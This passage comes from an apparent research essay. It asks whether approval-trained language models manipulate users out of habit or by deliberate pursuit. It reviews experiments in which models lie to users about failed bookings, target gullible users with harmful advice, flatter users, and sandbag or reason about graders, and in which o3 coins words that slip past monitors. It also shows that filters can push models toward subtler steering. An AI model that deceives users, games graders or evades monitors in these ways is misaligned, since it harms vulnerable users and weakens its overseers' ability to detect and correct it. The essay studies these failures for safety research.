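y*(e) = the y that maximises E[r | y, e],

which changes when e changes the best way to earn reward.

Suppose raters have taught an assistant to sound sure, and a user says he distrusts anyone who never admits a doubt. If sounding sure is only a reflex, the assistant will keep doing it. An assistant that pursues credibility might instead admit a doubt about some minor point so that the user trusts the rest. A third assistant might drop the confident tone without trying another way to gain trust, because the remark has weakened its tendency to seek credibility at all. This change wouldn't count as pursuit, because the new behaviour isn't aimed at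 credibility.

Pursuing a goal usually takes more reasoning than a reflex does, and often more steps. An agent that breaks into a server to find an answer key tries one route, sees it fail, and uses the failure to choose the next, which no fixed habit could do. But reasoning is hard to measure, because a model can do some of it in its activations without writing anything down. It is more practical to change the facts and see how the output responds.

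The case for implicit skill is compatible with agents sometimes pursuing reward in this way, because it concerns the behaviour that pleases raters in ordinary use. That behaviour may resemble a cruder sort of cheating. If every coding exercise in training kept its answers in the same folder, a model could get excellent marks by learning to open that folder first. On a user's laptop, where the folder doesn't exist, it would still begin each session by trying to open it. Its training record might look like that of a skilled cheat, even though it never learned how to find answers.

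### Why a good model of the reader may go unused

Training connects a model's knowledge to its behaviour only where the connection earns reward. A capable model can therefore infer a lot about its users and still rely on crude habits to please them.

A developer might believe that readers trust answers that come straight to the point, and write a rubric with the item "Does the answer open with a direct statement?" A second language model uses this item to grade the assistant's answers, and the assistant learns to open with direct statements. The grader is given only the item, not the developer's theory about readers' psychology, so it gives full marks even when a direct opening would put off a particular reader. The assistant therefore gains nothing by using its knowledge of that reader, and training never links this knowledge to how it opens an answer.

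The assistant may then have a very good representation of its user, which it uses to choose examples and guess what the user is working on, and also a stylistic habit that doesn't depend on that representation at all. It could explain to a user why the habit annoys her and then repeat it in the next paragraph. Some users of recent models complain of this, though researchers dispute how far such complaints generalise. Deleting the representation from the assistant's activations would change much of the answer but wouldn't restore a missing hedge. Finding that a model represents its users in detail is therefore poor evidence that it uses those representations to manipulate them.

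The argument depends on graders that are easy to satisfy in the same way every time. If graders saw the whole conversation and scored whether this particular reader would find the answer trustworthy, a model would lose marks for ignoring the reader's complaints. A company that wanted a model to tailor its persuasion to each user could probably train one with today's methods. Decoupling results from such simple grading and could disappear as graders improve.

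Graders also check more than style, so an answer with all the right flourishes can still fall short of full marks. A model could therefore gain from cleverer manipulation, including text designed to confuse the grader. If models rarely try this in conversation, the flourishes may already earn most of the available reward, as the argument from easy grading requires. But the attacks may also still be too difficult, or training may not have produced one that works yet. In either of the last two cases, the stylistic habits might not last beyond the next generation of models.

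### Following a rule without representing it

Philosophers have discussed a similar case involving a chess program. Daniel Dennett reported a programmer's remark that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could expect to spend the game chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program stated that aim. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes the passage and works out several ways a machine might come to play like this.

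The program could be moving its queen too early because of the order of its steps. Suppose it considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no good move with the others. If it favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will reach the queen too soon. It then acts as if only a queen move will do, without representing that assumption anywhere. In the same way, an assistant that wrote its answer first and added caveats only if it had room could lose them under a tight word limit.

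The surroundings could also supply what the program lacks. Cummins imagines directions to his house that consist only of turns to take and houses to count. They lead to the right door without stating where it is, but only because of how the streets are laid out. Similarly, the program might bring its queen out early because good opponents all exploit a weak opening in much the same way. This seems the closest parallel to manipulation by habit. A plain answer misleads readers who take the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty, but not readers who discount a confident tone. The model need not represent this fact about its readers, just as the directions need not include a map.

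Finally, the program might simply execute an instruction to bring the queen out early, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. Cummins denies that such a machine believes it should move its queen. The machine can reason from its representations of the pieces' positions and correct them, but it can't reason about the instruction or revise it in light of evidence, because it executes the instruction without representing it.

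Cummins makes the same distinction with a system for repairing appliances. A novice knows that an unplugged machine won't start, and infers that she should check the plug. An expert has the rule "if it won't start, check the plug" and skips the inference, which makes him faster and prone to different mistakes. Experts seem to have turned what they once worked out into a procedure. If models do the same, then early in training they might reason explicitly about what raters like, and later produce it without thinking about raters.

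*Inexplicit Information* also warns that inspecting a model's stored knowledge may not settle the matter, because the representations that count are the ones a system builds while it runs. A chess program with no mention of queens could still have the instruction "in circumstance C, set the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece", and would then set itself the goal of deploying the queen in most openings. Cummins puts this case aside as boring, but it is a serious possibility for language models. A model might have no stored plan about hedging, only a general tendency to work out what whoever grades a task wants, and still form the aim of sounding sure halfway through a conversation. Models that reason in writing before they answer have plenty of opportunity to form such aims.

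### Reasons that belong to the selection process

People who watch the assistant will naturally say that it hides its doubts in order to win approval. Another of Dennett's ideas, the free-floating rationale, explains how that could be true in a sense even if the assistant has no such purpose. *Nature's Mind* (2005) illustrates the idea with ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The ants are only reacting to a chemical and have no concept of death or hygiene, but natural selection preserved the behaviour because it kept nests clean. Dennett credits this reason to Mother Nature, meaning that no mind ever had to think of it.

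Approval training could give a model habits with free-floating rationales, which are reasons for a behavior that the model itself doesn't represent. For example, "It hides doubts because raters reward confidence" would explain why training kept the habit, but would not describe anything in the network. The test for a reflex also works on ants. If they respond only to the chemical that dead ants give off, they should carry a healthy nestmate out of the nest when it smells of that chemical, even though this does nothing for hygiene.

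The comparison can't show that any particular model lacks a purpose of its own. Natural selection also produced human beings, who plan their lies. A selection process without foresight can produce creatures that plan ahead, if planning helps them often enough.

### The analogy with self-deception

A model might represent a deception even if it didn't need to, but von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, offer a reason why selection might work against doing so. They argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because conscious liars give themselves away. Someone who believes his own story shows no signs of lying, avoids the mental effort that lying takes, and may face milder punishment if others discover the truth. People who overrate themselves can also gain social advantages by displaying more confidence than they have earned.

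In AI training, a monitor that looks for signs of deceit could play the part of the suspicious audience. Suppose two versions of the assistant hide the same doubt, and each earns 1 point from the rater. One writes in its chain of thought that the rater won't notice the answer is shaky, while the other writes nothing of the kind. If a monitor catches the first version half the time and deducts 1 point, its expected reward is

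1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5,

and the second version wins. Where training also penalises long reasoning, the version without a plan saves effort as well.

A model that deceived itself in the strict sense would still contain deceit. In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, Pinker (2011) accepts that an arms race between liars and their audiences could produce self-deception, but complains that psychologists apply the theory too freely. The term makes sense only if a system has two representations of the same thing, one accurate and one not, and the part with the accurate one controls what the other part receives. A thermostat that reads too high is wrong but not self-deceived, because it has no accurate reading to hide. An assistant that truly deceived itself would still contain the truth and some process that managed it. A monitor that read only the assistant's text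 might find nothing, while a probe of its internal states could still succeed. The analogy therefore gives more support to the prediction that models will hide their intent than to the prediction that they will have none.

The arms race also depends on an audience that looks for deceit, and Pinker thinks the evolutionary explanation fails without one. Ordinary raters see an answer and grade it. They can't see the model's intentions, so they put no pressure on it to conceal them.

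Pinker's other argument supports the implicit view more strongly. Only behaviour helps or harms an organism, so selection doesn't favour one internal process over another if both produce the same behaviour. But some processes also affect other behaviour. A man who keeps dressing too warmly should change his rule about when to wear a sweater. If he instead altered his thermometer to read five degrees high, he would also leave his potted plants outside on freezing nights. When several decisions use the same information, changing one decision rule is better than corrupting the information.

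This suggests which part of the assistant approval training should change. Suppose the assistant hedges whenever its confidence is below 80%, and it has an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Training could inflate its internal estimate to 85% or lower the threshold for hedging to 50%. Either change removes the hedge and pleases the rater. But if the assistant also searches the web whenever its confidence is below 70%, the inflated estimate will make it skip a search it needs. Where training rewards correct answers as well as confident ones, it should therefore lower the threshold. The assistant would then still estimate its confidence accurately, but follow a rule that leaves its doubt out of the answer, without considering what the reader will believe.

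Pinker adds in passing that if only one rule uses a representation, the system doesn't need the representation, because it can merge with the rule into a single reflex. A representation of the rater's beliefs would be redundant in this way if the assistant used it only to remove hedges, but worth keeping if it also helped the assistant choose its sources, its level of detail and which errors to correct. Having several uses is the same condition that favoured a general model of evaluators over 1,000 separate habits, so the two sides disagree mainly about how often training meets it.

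### When evaluators vary or learn

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without it. In this model, more diverse training favours the reasoning. Each tenfold drop in the reasoning's starting probability raises the diversity needed for training to favour it by a roughly constant factor.

A cruder calculation shows where a line like that could come from. Suppose that in each of D training environments, a model reasons about reward with probability p and otherwise follows a habit that is useful only there. Every rewarded output strengthens whatever produced it by one unit, and both routes earn full reward. After one output in each environment, each habit has gained 1 − p on average. The reasoning is shared between environments, so it has gained Dp. It grows faster than the habits when

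Dp > 1 − p, or roughly D > 1/p.

Reasoning about reward takes about 1,000 environments to gain the advantage if the model does it once in 1,000 attempts, and about 10,000 if the model does it once in 10,000.

Both assumptions in this calculation favor the reasoning. If only a tenth of what the model learns about one grader carries over to the others, the reasoning needs about ten times as many environments. Some habits also work in more than one environment. Leaving out hedges, for example, might please every evaluator in training. The habit would then gain D(1 − p), and the reasoning couldn't catch up as long as p is below one half. Even where evaluators reward different things, training could produce a collection of conditional habits, such as one style for graders that run code and another for people who skim.

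Evaluators who learn are a harder test, and much depends on how fast they learn. Suppose raters notice that the assistant's plain answers are often wrong and begin to mark them down. The company collects new ratings and retrains the assistant, which picks up a new habit, perhaps putting a vague caveat in the last line, where few people read it. After many rounds, its manipulation could be very subtle. Christiano's story describes this process, which doesn't require a model that adapts by itself because each retraining changes its behavior to suit the new ratings.

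An assistant's parameters are fixed during a conversation, so if a user becomes suspicious halfway through, the assistant has to work out a response on the spot. If training included many such users and rewarded assistants for keeping the users' approval, it would select for noticing suspicion and dealing with it. The case for implicit skill is therefore strongest for short exchanges judged once, at the end, and weakest for long ones in which the evaluator can ask questions.

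### Habits that grow by degrees

Critics of the distinction between reflex and pursuit reply that a reflex can gradually turn into pursuit. As training becomes more varied, the reflex comes to occur only under certain conditions. It then depends on parts of the network that track useful facts about the situation, and training improves those parts because the reflex relies on them.

The assistant's habit could develop like this:

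1. It leaves out hedges everywhere.
2. It leaves them out unless the user's message contains words such as "how sure are you?".
3. It leaves them out unless its activations indicate that the user is an expert.
4. It leaves them out when its activations indicate both that its answer is shaky and that this user has no means of checking it.

Each step is a small change that a slightly wider range of raters would reward. Nobody would call the first version a plan, but the last comes close to acting on the thought that the answer may be wrong and the reader won't find out. The last version also uses the model's representation of the reader, which a habit need not do according to the decoupling argument.

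Written reasoning blurs the line further. An assistant might note in its chain of thought, for good reasons, that the user is a student with no access to a library. The assistant has then done the difficult thinking openly, so a habit that acts on later words only needs to react to this conclusion, and the written reasoning need not mention hedges or approval. Christiano accepts a similar blur in the larger story, with no clean line between a system whose measurable goal has stopped matching what people want and one that no longer pursues that goal at all.

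This objection seriously weakens the idea that manipulation becomes explicit at a particular moment. It does less to weaken the distinction between implicit and explicit manipulation, since differences of degree can be large and researchers can measure them. One way to measure them is to use Cummins's requirement that a belief be available for reasoning and open to evidence. Even a sophisticated habit can fall well short of that. In the fourth version above, the information that the user can't check affects only the assistant's hedges. If the assistant also used that information to choose which sources to cite and which mistakes to correct, and revised it when the user mentioned a friend who could look things up, the information would function largely as a belief about what the user will find out.

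## What models learn when users' approval is the reward

The experiment most relevant to the dispute used models that are now small and old. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to deceive and manipulate those users. Most runs used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that already had safety training. The largest model, from the Gemma-2 family, had 27 billion parameters. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what a weak model learns from approval training than about what a model with detailed knowledge of its own training would learn.

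### Repeated training on thumbs up and down

In each round of training, the model held a new batch of conversations. Another language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated the first model's replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) to make the liked replies more likely and the disliked ones less likely. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising. New behaviour could come only from random variation in the model's replies.

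Williams and colleagues ran this training in four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about a habit such as gambling or drug use and wanted encouragement, which the trained model gave. When a pharmacist with a lottery addiction considered stealing medication to sell, the model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic. In a third, users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree with them however extreme their views were.

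The fourth setting is the most useful for judging intent. Users asked for help booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried to book, or to raise doubts about whether the user should go.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and Gemma-2 models of three sizes also became more harmful. Some of what the models learned carried over to other settings. For example, a model trained only to advise hesitant users consistently lied about bookings. This is some evidence that training had strengthened something more general than a set of phrases, but it could be a broad tendency to give people good news, which doesn't require representing what they will believe.

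The lie about the booking looks like a clear case of planting a false belief, because it pleases the user only if the user believes it. But the model didn't have to work out what the user knew, because it was told in its prompt that users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. The model may have used this information, or it may have learned that "your flight is booked" earns better ratings than "there was an error". Either would produce the same lies, so the ratings can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

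### When only 2% of users are gameable

Most real users would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who could be led to approve of harmful replies, and a larger group who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to manipulate them and to behave properly with nearly everyone else.

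A simplified set of payoffs shows why. Suppose that a manipulative reply earns +1 from a gameable user and −1 from any other user, and that an honest reply earns 0 from everyone. The average rewards are then:

- manipulating everyone: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96
- manipulating no one: 0
- manipulating only gameable users: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = +0.02

Manipulation raises the average reward only slightly, but training compares individual conversations, and with a gameable user the manipulative reply scores a full point higher. Training therefore favours a model that can tell gameable users from others.

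The rarer gameable users are, the more accurate the model has to be. If it manipulates a fraction t of gameable users and mistakenly manipulates a fraction f of the others, its average reward is

0.02t − 0.98f,

which is positive only if t is more than 49 times f. In one variant of the experiment, all users began with the same messages, so the model had to identify the gameable ones from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Half the users in this variant were gameable, and at that rate such rough targeting pays:

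0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.20 = +0.275.

With 2% gameable users it would lose:

0.02 × 0.75 − 0.98 × 0.20 = −0.181.

The model in the main experiment had much better information because each conversation began with notes about the user. These notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

The model could have learned to target gullible users without understanding what gullible people are like, because following a reliable cue would earn it just as much reward. Williams and colleagues tested this by removing the references to gullibility and giving gameable users a fondness for red, such as a lucky red armband, and everyone else a fondness for blue. Liking red doesn't make a person easier to manipulate, so an understanding of people could not have helped the model pick its targets. It still learned the harmful behaviour, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility.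 Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful, so that it tries harmful replies less often.

The result with colours shows that targeting doesn't require explicit intent, but it doesn't show that the model had none. Red might have activated a representation of a user who wants encouragement, and that representation might have shaped the reply. Alternatively, the model might have had two styles of answer and a switch between them. Either mechanism would have produced the same conversations and ratings.

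In some further tests, the model's behavior looks more like a switch triggered by the user's profile. When a user with no profile asked whether to try methamphetamine, the trained model advised strongly against it. When the researchers added a two-line profile saying that the user depended on the chatbot and took its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug. In a more extreme test, the user had always opposed taking methamphetamine, and the profile said that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. A model pursuing this user's approval should at least have considered that he might prefer to hear "no". But the profile also said that he believed whatever the chatbot told him, so the recommendation might have pleased him.

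### Why users are easier to target than paid raters

A paid rater usually reads a finished answer to somebody else's question, so the model has no information about the person who will score it and can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. Users score their own conversations, where their questions often reveal their opinions and their replies show what they like. A product with a memory may also keep notes on their work, relationships and worries. Williams and colleagues mention that paid raters who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because they give it similar clues.

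This difference matters for the argument that a model needs varied evaluators before it has a reason to model them. Training on users' feedback can provide far more variety than a single reward model, along with the information needed to tell users apart. The 2024 experiment had only two kinds of therapy user, so the model could earn nearly all the reward with two styles of reply and one cue for choosing between them. A general model of users would be more useful if there were thousands of kinds, each needing different treatment.

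### Motivated reasoning

To study the model's reasoning, Williams and colleagues also told a therapist model trained with 10% gameable users to think in a private scratchpad before replying. In most scratchpads, the model justified its harmful advice as good for the user. In many, it was also openly willing to manipulate him, supposedly for his own benefit. It planned to recommend a small dose of methamphetamine to a restaurant owner who was three days clean so that he could keep his job, and wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". Plainly harmful motives were rare, but in one case the model wrote that it wanted "to maintain a sense of control and power" over the user's life.

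Some of the reasoning distorted the facts. In the test with the thousands of doctors, the model reversed their warning in one scratchpad and claimed that the user would die if he didn't take the drug. Williams and colleagues call this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). The model finds reasons for whatever behaviour training rewarded, much as people do for conclusions they already favour. They saw reasoning lead the model away from harmful advice only once, in the one attempt out of 20 that advised against methamphetamine.

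Those who expect explicit modelling can point to the scratchpads, which contain much of what claim 4 requires: the trait that makes the user vulnerable, a prediction of how he will react and a plan for wording the reply accordingly. When someone posing as an outside observer asked why the model had given other people the opposite advice, its answer was that it had tailored its reply to the user's character. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the observer's question had already mentioned that the other people had different character traits.

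Those who expect implicit skill can reply that the model had no scratchpad while it learned to manipulate, so approval training never rewarded any of these thoughts. If a model is already disposed to recommend the drug, the reasons it has to write first will tend to fit that recommendation. Williams and colleagues also pushed the model hard to find a motive. They told it to justify its goals, keep going until it reached the "root" of its motivation, and then question that too. They adopted this prompt because milder ones produced only vague claims about helping the user. None of the scratchpads they print mentions ratings or feedback, which would be surprising if the model were reasoning about how to win approval.

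Using a scratchpad could also change the model's behavior. In the booking setting, a model without one typically pretended that the tool had worked and made up details. With a scratchpad, it still hid the error but stopped making up details. Its written reasoning therefore can't simply be a record of what happens when it replies directly.

Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. If the scratchpads accurately recorded how the model reached its replies, they would be evidence of intent to manipulate, roughly as Ward and colleagues define intent. But earlier studies had found that language models' written reasoning can misrepresent how they reach their answers. Williams and colleagues speculate that the model may have learned to give users these justifications and then repeated them in the scratchpad. If so, the benevolent reasons began as part of the manipulation and did not guide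 it.

A follow-up paper, *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025), suggests that motivated reasoning is less specific to manipulation than it first appeared. Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B to reason in writing before it answered, so training reinforced both the reasoning and the answers. Different versions learned to comply with harmful requests, to prefer safe or risky options, or to prefer immediate or delayed payoffs. Each model was then given written principles that required the opposite behavior. As training went on, the models followed these principles less often and increasingly distorted them to justify what training had rewarded.

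For the choices about risk and delay, the reward came from a fixed label marking one option as correct. The models had no evaluator to fool, yet they wrote the same style of reasoning. They seem to write this way when a trained habit conflicts with an instruction, whether or not the habit involves manipulating anyone.

Howe and Carroll also separate motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning is unfaithful if the text misreports how the model reached its answer, and motivated if the process itself was biased towards a conclusion. A model could faithfully write down a biased process, in which case its scratchpad would contain no plan to deceive because none existed, only a bad argument that the model in some sense accepted. To measure the bias, Howe and Carroll had another language model score each piece of reasoning from 1 to 5. Its scores came within one point of a human author's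 in 46 of 50 cases. The scores are decent evidence that the text became more strained, but the judge saw only the text, so they can't establish what the model represented internally.

### Benchmarks and filters

Standard tests would have missed most of the harm in the 2024 experiment. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The scores barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. Adding ordinary safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the manipulation in therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. The targeted behaviour is hard to find, however the model represents what it is doing, because it depends on a cue about the user that ordinary test questions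 don't include.

Filtering the training data often reduced the harm. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, removed conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn from them. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead. One user planning a trip to Bali had mentioned being worried about monkeys at the temples. After an error in the flight search, the chatbot planned to reassure the user and suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys.

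The model could have switched from lying to subtle steering without knowing that the filter existed. In the basic version, the researchers discarded rejected conversations, so lies stopped earning reward, while subtle steering still got past the filter and pleased users. Selection alone can explain this change, whereas a person who made the same switch after an inspector arrived would probably be trying to evade the inspector. Christiano's story describes the same process on a larger scale, with each improvement in oversight leaving the manipulation it doesn't detect.

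In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. It learned from borderline examples that passed the filter, and its behaviour then became more extreme than the behaviour in those examples. Removing the worst examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will behave no worse than the ones that remain.

### Approval from real users

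OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 created a similar incentive in a product with a very large number of users by making their clicks part of the reward. In its fuller account, OpenAI says that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this was generally true. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

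As in the 2024 experiment, the model did well on the usual checks. OpenAI's automated tests found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could delay a release. It launched the update based on the users' reactions. Two days later, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the damage, and it withdrew the update soon afterwards.

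The episode is good evidence that users' approval can push a deployed model towards flattery. It is almost no evidence about intent, because OpenAI describes the rewards and the behaviour but reports no examination of the model's activations or reasoning. The role of memory is suggestive, since a model that flatters people more when it has notes on them is using information about them, but the red armbands show that this can take very little understanding.

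Meta's work on heart emojis is a simpler example. About 0.1% of its chatbot's messages received a heart, and users often gave one as they ended a pleasant conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that a Llama model trained with a strong reward for predicted hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Models optimised too strongly for hearts began repeating farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Farewells and hearts already occurred together in the data, so a reward model that had learned the association could have produced the habit without the chatbot representing anyone's feelings. The researchers didn't measure intent, and this behaviour is little evidence of it.

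Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, tried to predict such problems before release. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network on real conversations to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, such as agreeing, complaining or returning within a few days. In simulated conversations, a language model wrote several candidate replies at each turn, and the system chose the reply with the best predicted effect. When the system chose replies only to make users agree, predicted return visits rose 95% as much as they did with a carefully balanced mix of goals. But when it chose replies to increase agreement and similar signals, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in distress to people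 disclosing less, not to their feeling better.

In this setup, the language model that writes the replies never changes. Sycophancy comes from choosing among replies it would have written anyway, so a detector that examined the writer for a new intention would find none. The system's explicit prediction of how the user will respond is in the separate network. Zhu and colleagues then trained the writer to produce high-scoring replies on its own, which is how the live version works. This training could in principle replace the prediction with a habit, as when an expert turns worked-out knowledge into a procedure. But the transfer was imperfect. Choosing among replies made users agree more, while the trained writers either lowered the rate of agreement or left it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues did not measure what the writer came to represent.

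### Competing for an audience

Approval can also mean being chosen over a rival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the winning message and the thoughts the model had written before it. The other also trained the model to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two messages.

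If manipulation depends on modelling the evaluator, lessons in the evaluator's thoughts should make it worse. El and Zou used GPT-4o to count the messages that misstated the facts:

| False content in | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on the audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
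| Campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Competition made the messages less truthful in every case except Llama's social media posts, even though the models were instructed to stick to the facts. Adding the audience's thoughts to the training had no consistent effect. Compared with training on winning messages alone, it raised the rate of false content in three cases, lowered it in two and made no difference in one. This is weak evidence against the idea that better knowledge of evaluators leads to more deception. The test is limited because the models learned to predict reactions to messages they could see, and may not have used that skill when writing new ones.

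El and Zou's "probes" are GPT-4o's judgements of text and don't read activations. They can identify a false statement but not why the model made it. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no such material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. The silicone claim might have been a sales tactic, but adding two deaths has no obvious benefit, so a careless error seems at least as likely as deliberate deception in that case.

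*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claims about intent, but it involves no training of the network. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts against rivals. The client couldn't see each bidder's profile of its real costs and abilities. After a session, the model reflected on the result and rewrote its own strategy in words. When the instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged deception, one revision raised GPT-5's share of wins from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a false claim from 64% to 78%. The models were already lying most of the time, so the revision mainly made them more successful and somewhat more deceptive.

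Ying and colleagues infer intent from the models' written reflections. When the models reflected without guidance, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%, and both recognised all of their own lies afterwards. But this part of the study used the version of the game whose instructions permitted bidders to misrepresent themselves if it helped them win, which makes a written decision to lie much less surprising. Some models excused their lies as bluffing or said they had followed instructions.

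These reflections are still better evidence of explicit planning than anything in the 2024 experiment, because the model reads its written strategy before bidding, so the strategy can affect what it does. They show that capable models can put a deceptive plan into words and use it. Strategies from a version that encouraged deception also worked in nine unfamiliar scenarios, where Gemini and Qwen won every contract with them. Qwen won only 67% with a strategy developed under instructions to be honest. This fits the claim that one general plan can replace many separate habits.

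However, the method makes explicit plans almost inevitable, because only a written strategy can change between sessions. Approval training changes the network's parameters, so it doesn't require a written strategy.

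## How far models represent their graders during training

The experiments on users' approval measured ratings, replies and written reasoning, mostly in small models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since searched much more capable models for signs that they think about how they are scored. OpenAI examined its models' written reasoning, and Anthropic examined both written reasoning and activations. Most of the evidence concerns graders such as hidden tests and language models that apply rubrics, and much less of it concerns the people who rate a chatbot's answers.

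### What o3 wrote during training

OpenAI's metagaming study follows o3 through part of a training run that rewarded success on hard tasks and came before any safety training. OpenAI ran alignment tests from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, on successive versions of the model. The share of answers that mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model's training included no tasks of this kind.

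The model never mentioned alignment tests on hard engineering tasks, so it wasn't just repeating a learned phrase everywhere. But metagaming in general rose on engineering tasks too. OpenAI has seen similar increases in more recent training runs.

A model that writes more will tend to mention graders more often. OpenAI checked for this effect in a test where the model records values above a permitted limit and can falsify its log to avoid a penalty. Metagaming rose steadily over training while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't explain the increase in that test. The early model might still have thought about graders without writing it down.

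In another test, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would prevent it. Over training, the model talked more about being evaluated only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose. If this talk were just a verbal habit, it should have increased in both versions.

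In some passages, the model not only notices a test but reasons about how it might be graded. In one scenario, the model answers a survey privately and then gives a copy of its answers to a safety review board, which can deny it upgrades if it seems too power-seeking. The model wrote that the board couldn't check the copy and concluded, "So we can lie". It then wrote that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers and penalise any changes. In the log test, it considered whether a language model would score its reply for believability.

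These passages contain much of what claim 4 requires, including a judgement about what someone can find out. But metagaming can discourage deceit as well as assist it. In the survey passage, the model considers lying to the board, which is part of the scenario, but imagining a grader outside the scenario gives it a reason not to lie.

Models' reasoning about graders is also only loosely connected to their behaviour. In the survey test, the model considered more and more possibilities about what might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. OpenAI adds that the model's written reasoning doesn't directly show why it took those actions. The model did search its surroundings more often for the grader it assumed was there, which matched the change in its written reasoning. Successful cheating stayed very rare across the training tasks during this period.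 If training rewarded metagaming, it probably did so mainly because guessing what a grader will reward often helps a model do the task properly.

### "Watchers" and "scoreboard"

During training, o3 used unexpected words, including "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", for whatever observed or scored it. It rarely used them early on, but later used them more often, and more often to refer to something outside the scenario. OpenAI's researchers noticed this only after extensive manual reading, because the words look harmless on their own.

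The new vocabulary makes metagaming harder to count. A monitor that searched for "grader" or "test" would miss a sentence about what the watchers will accept, and it could report a fall in metagaming when only the wording had changed. Rewarding a model for solving tasks does not by itself keep its reasoning readable, so other models may well develop private vocabularies too.

The new words may be evidence that o3 had formed a general concept of an overseer, as the argument from generality predicts, or they may be vague because its idea of what was overseeing it was vague. The model also used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI" in five of the alignment tests, usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. But in one passage about the falsified log, it referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" as if it made no difference which one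 it was in.

OpenAI's steering experiments support the view that o3 didn't cleanly separate evaluation from deployment. OpenAI built directions in the activations from pairs of prompts that contrasted the two, then steered o3 along them. The results were inconsistent, and in some tests steering in either direction removed the misaligned actions. OpenAI concluded that this contrast probably isn't the concept the model uses. A concept of being watched or scored, in any setting, would fit o3's written reasoning better.

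### Better motives or silence

After the early run, o3 went through further training, including safety training, before its release. The effect on metagaming varied greatly between tests:

| Test | End of the early run | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose to allow deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the coding test, the model gets an impossible software task and may falsely claim to have finished it. Metagaming hardly fell in this test, so later training doesn't reliably remove it.

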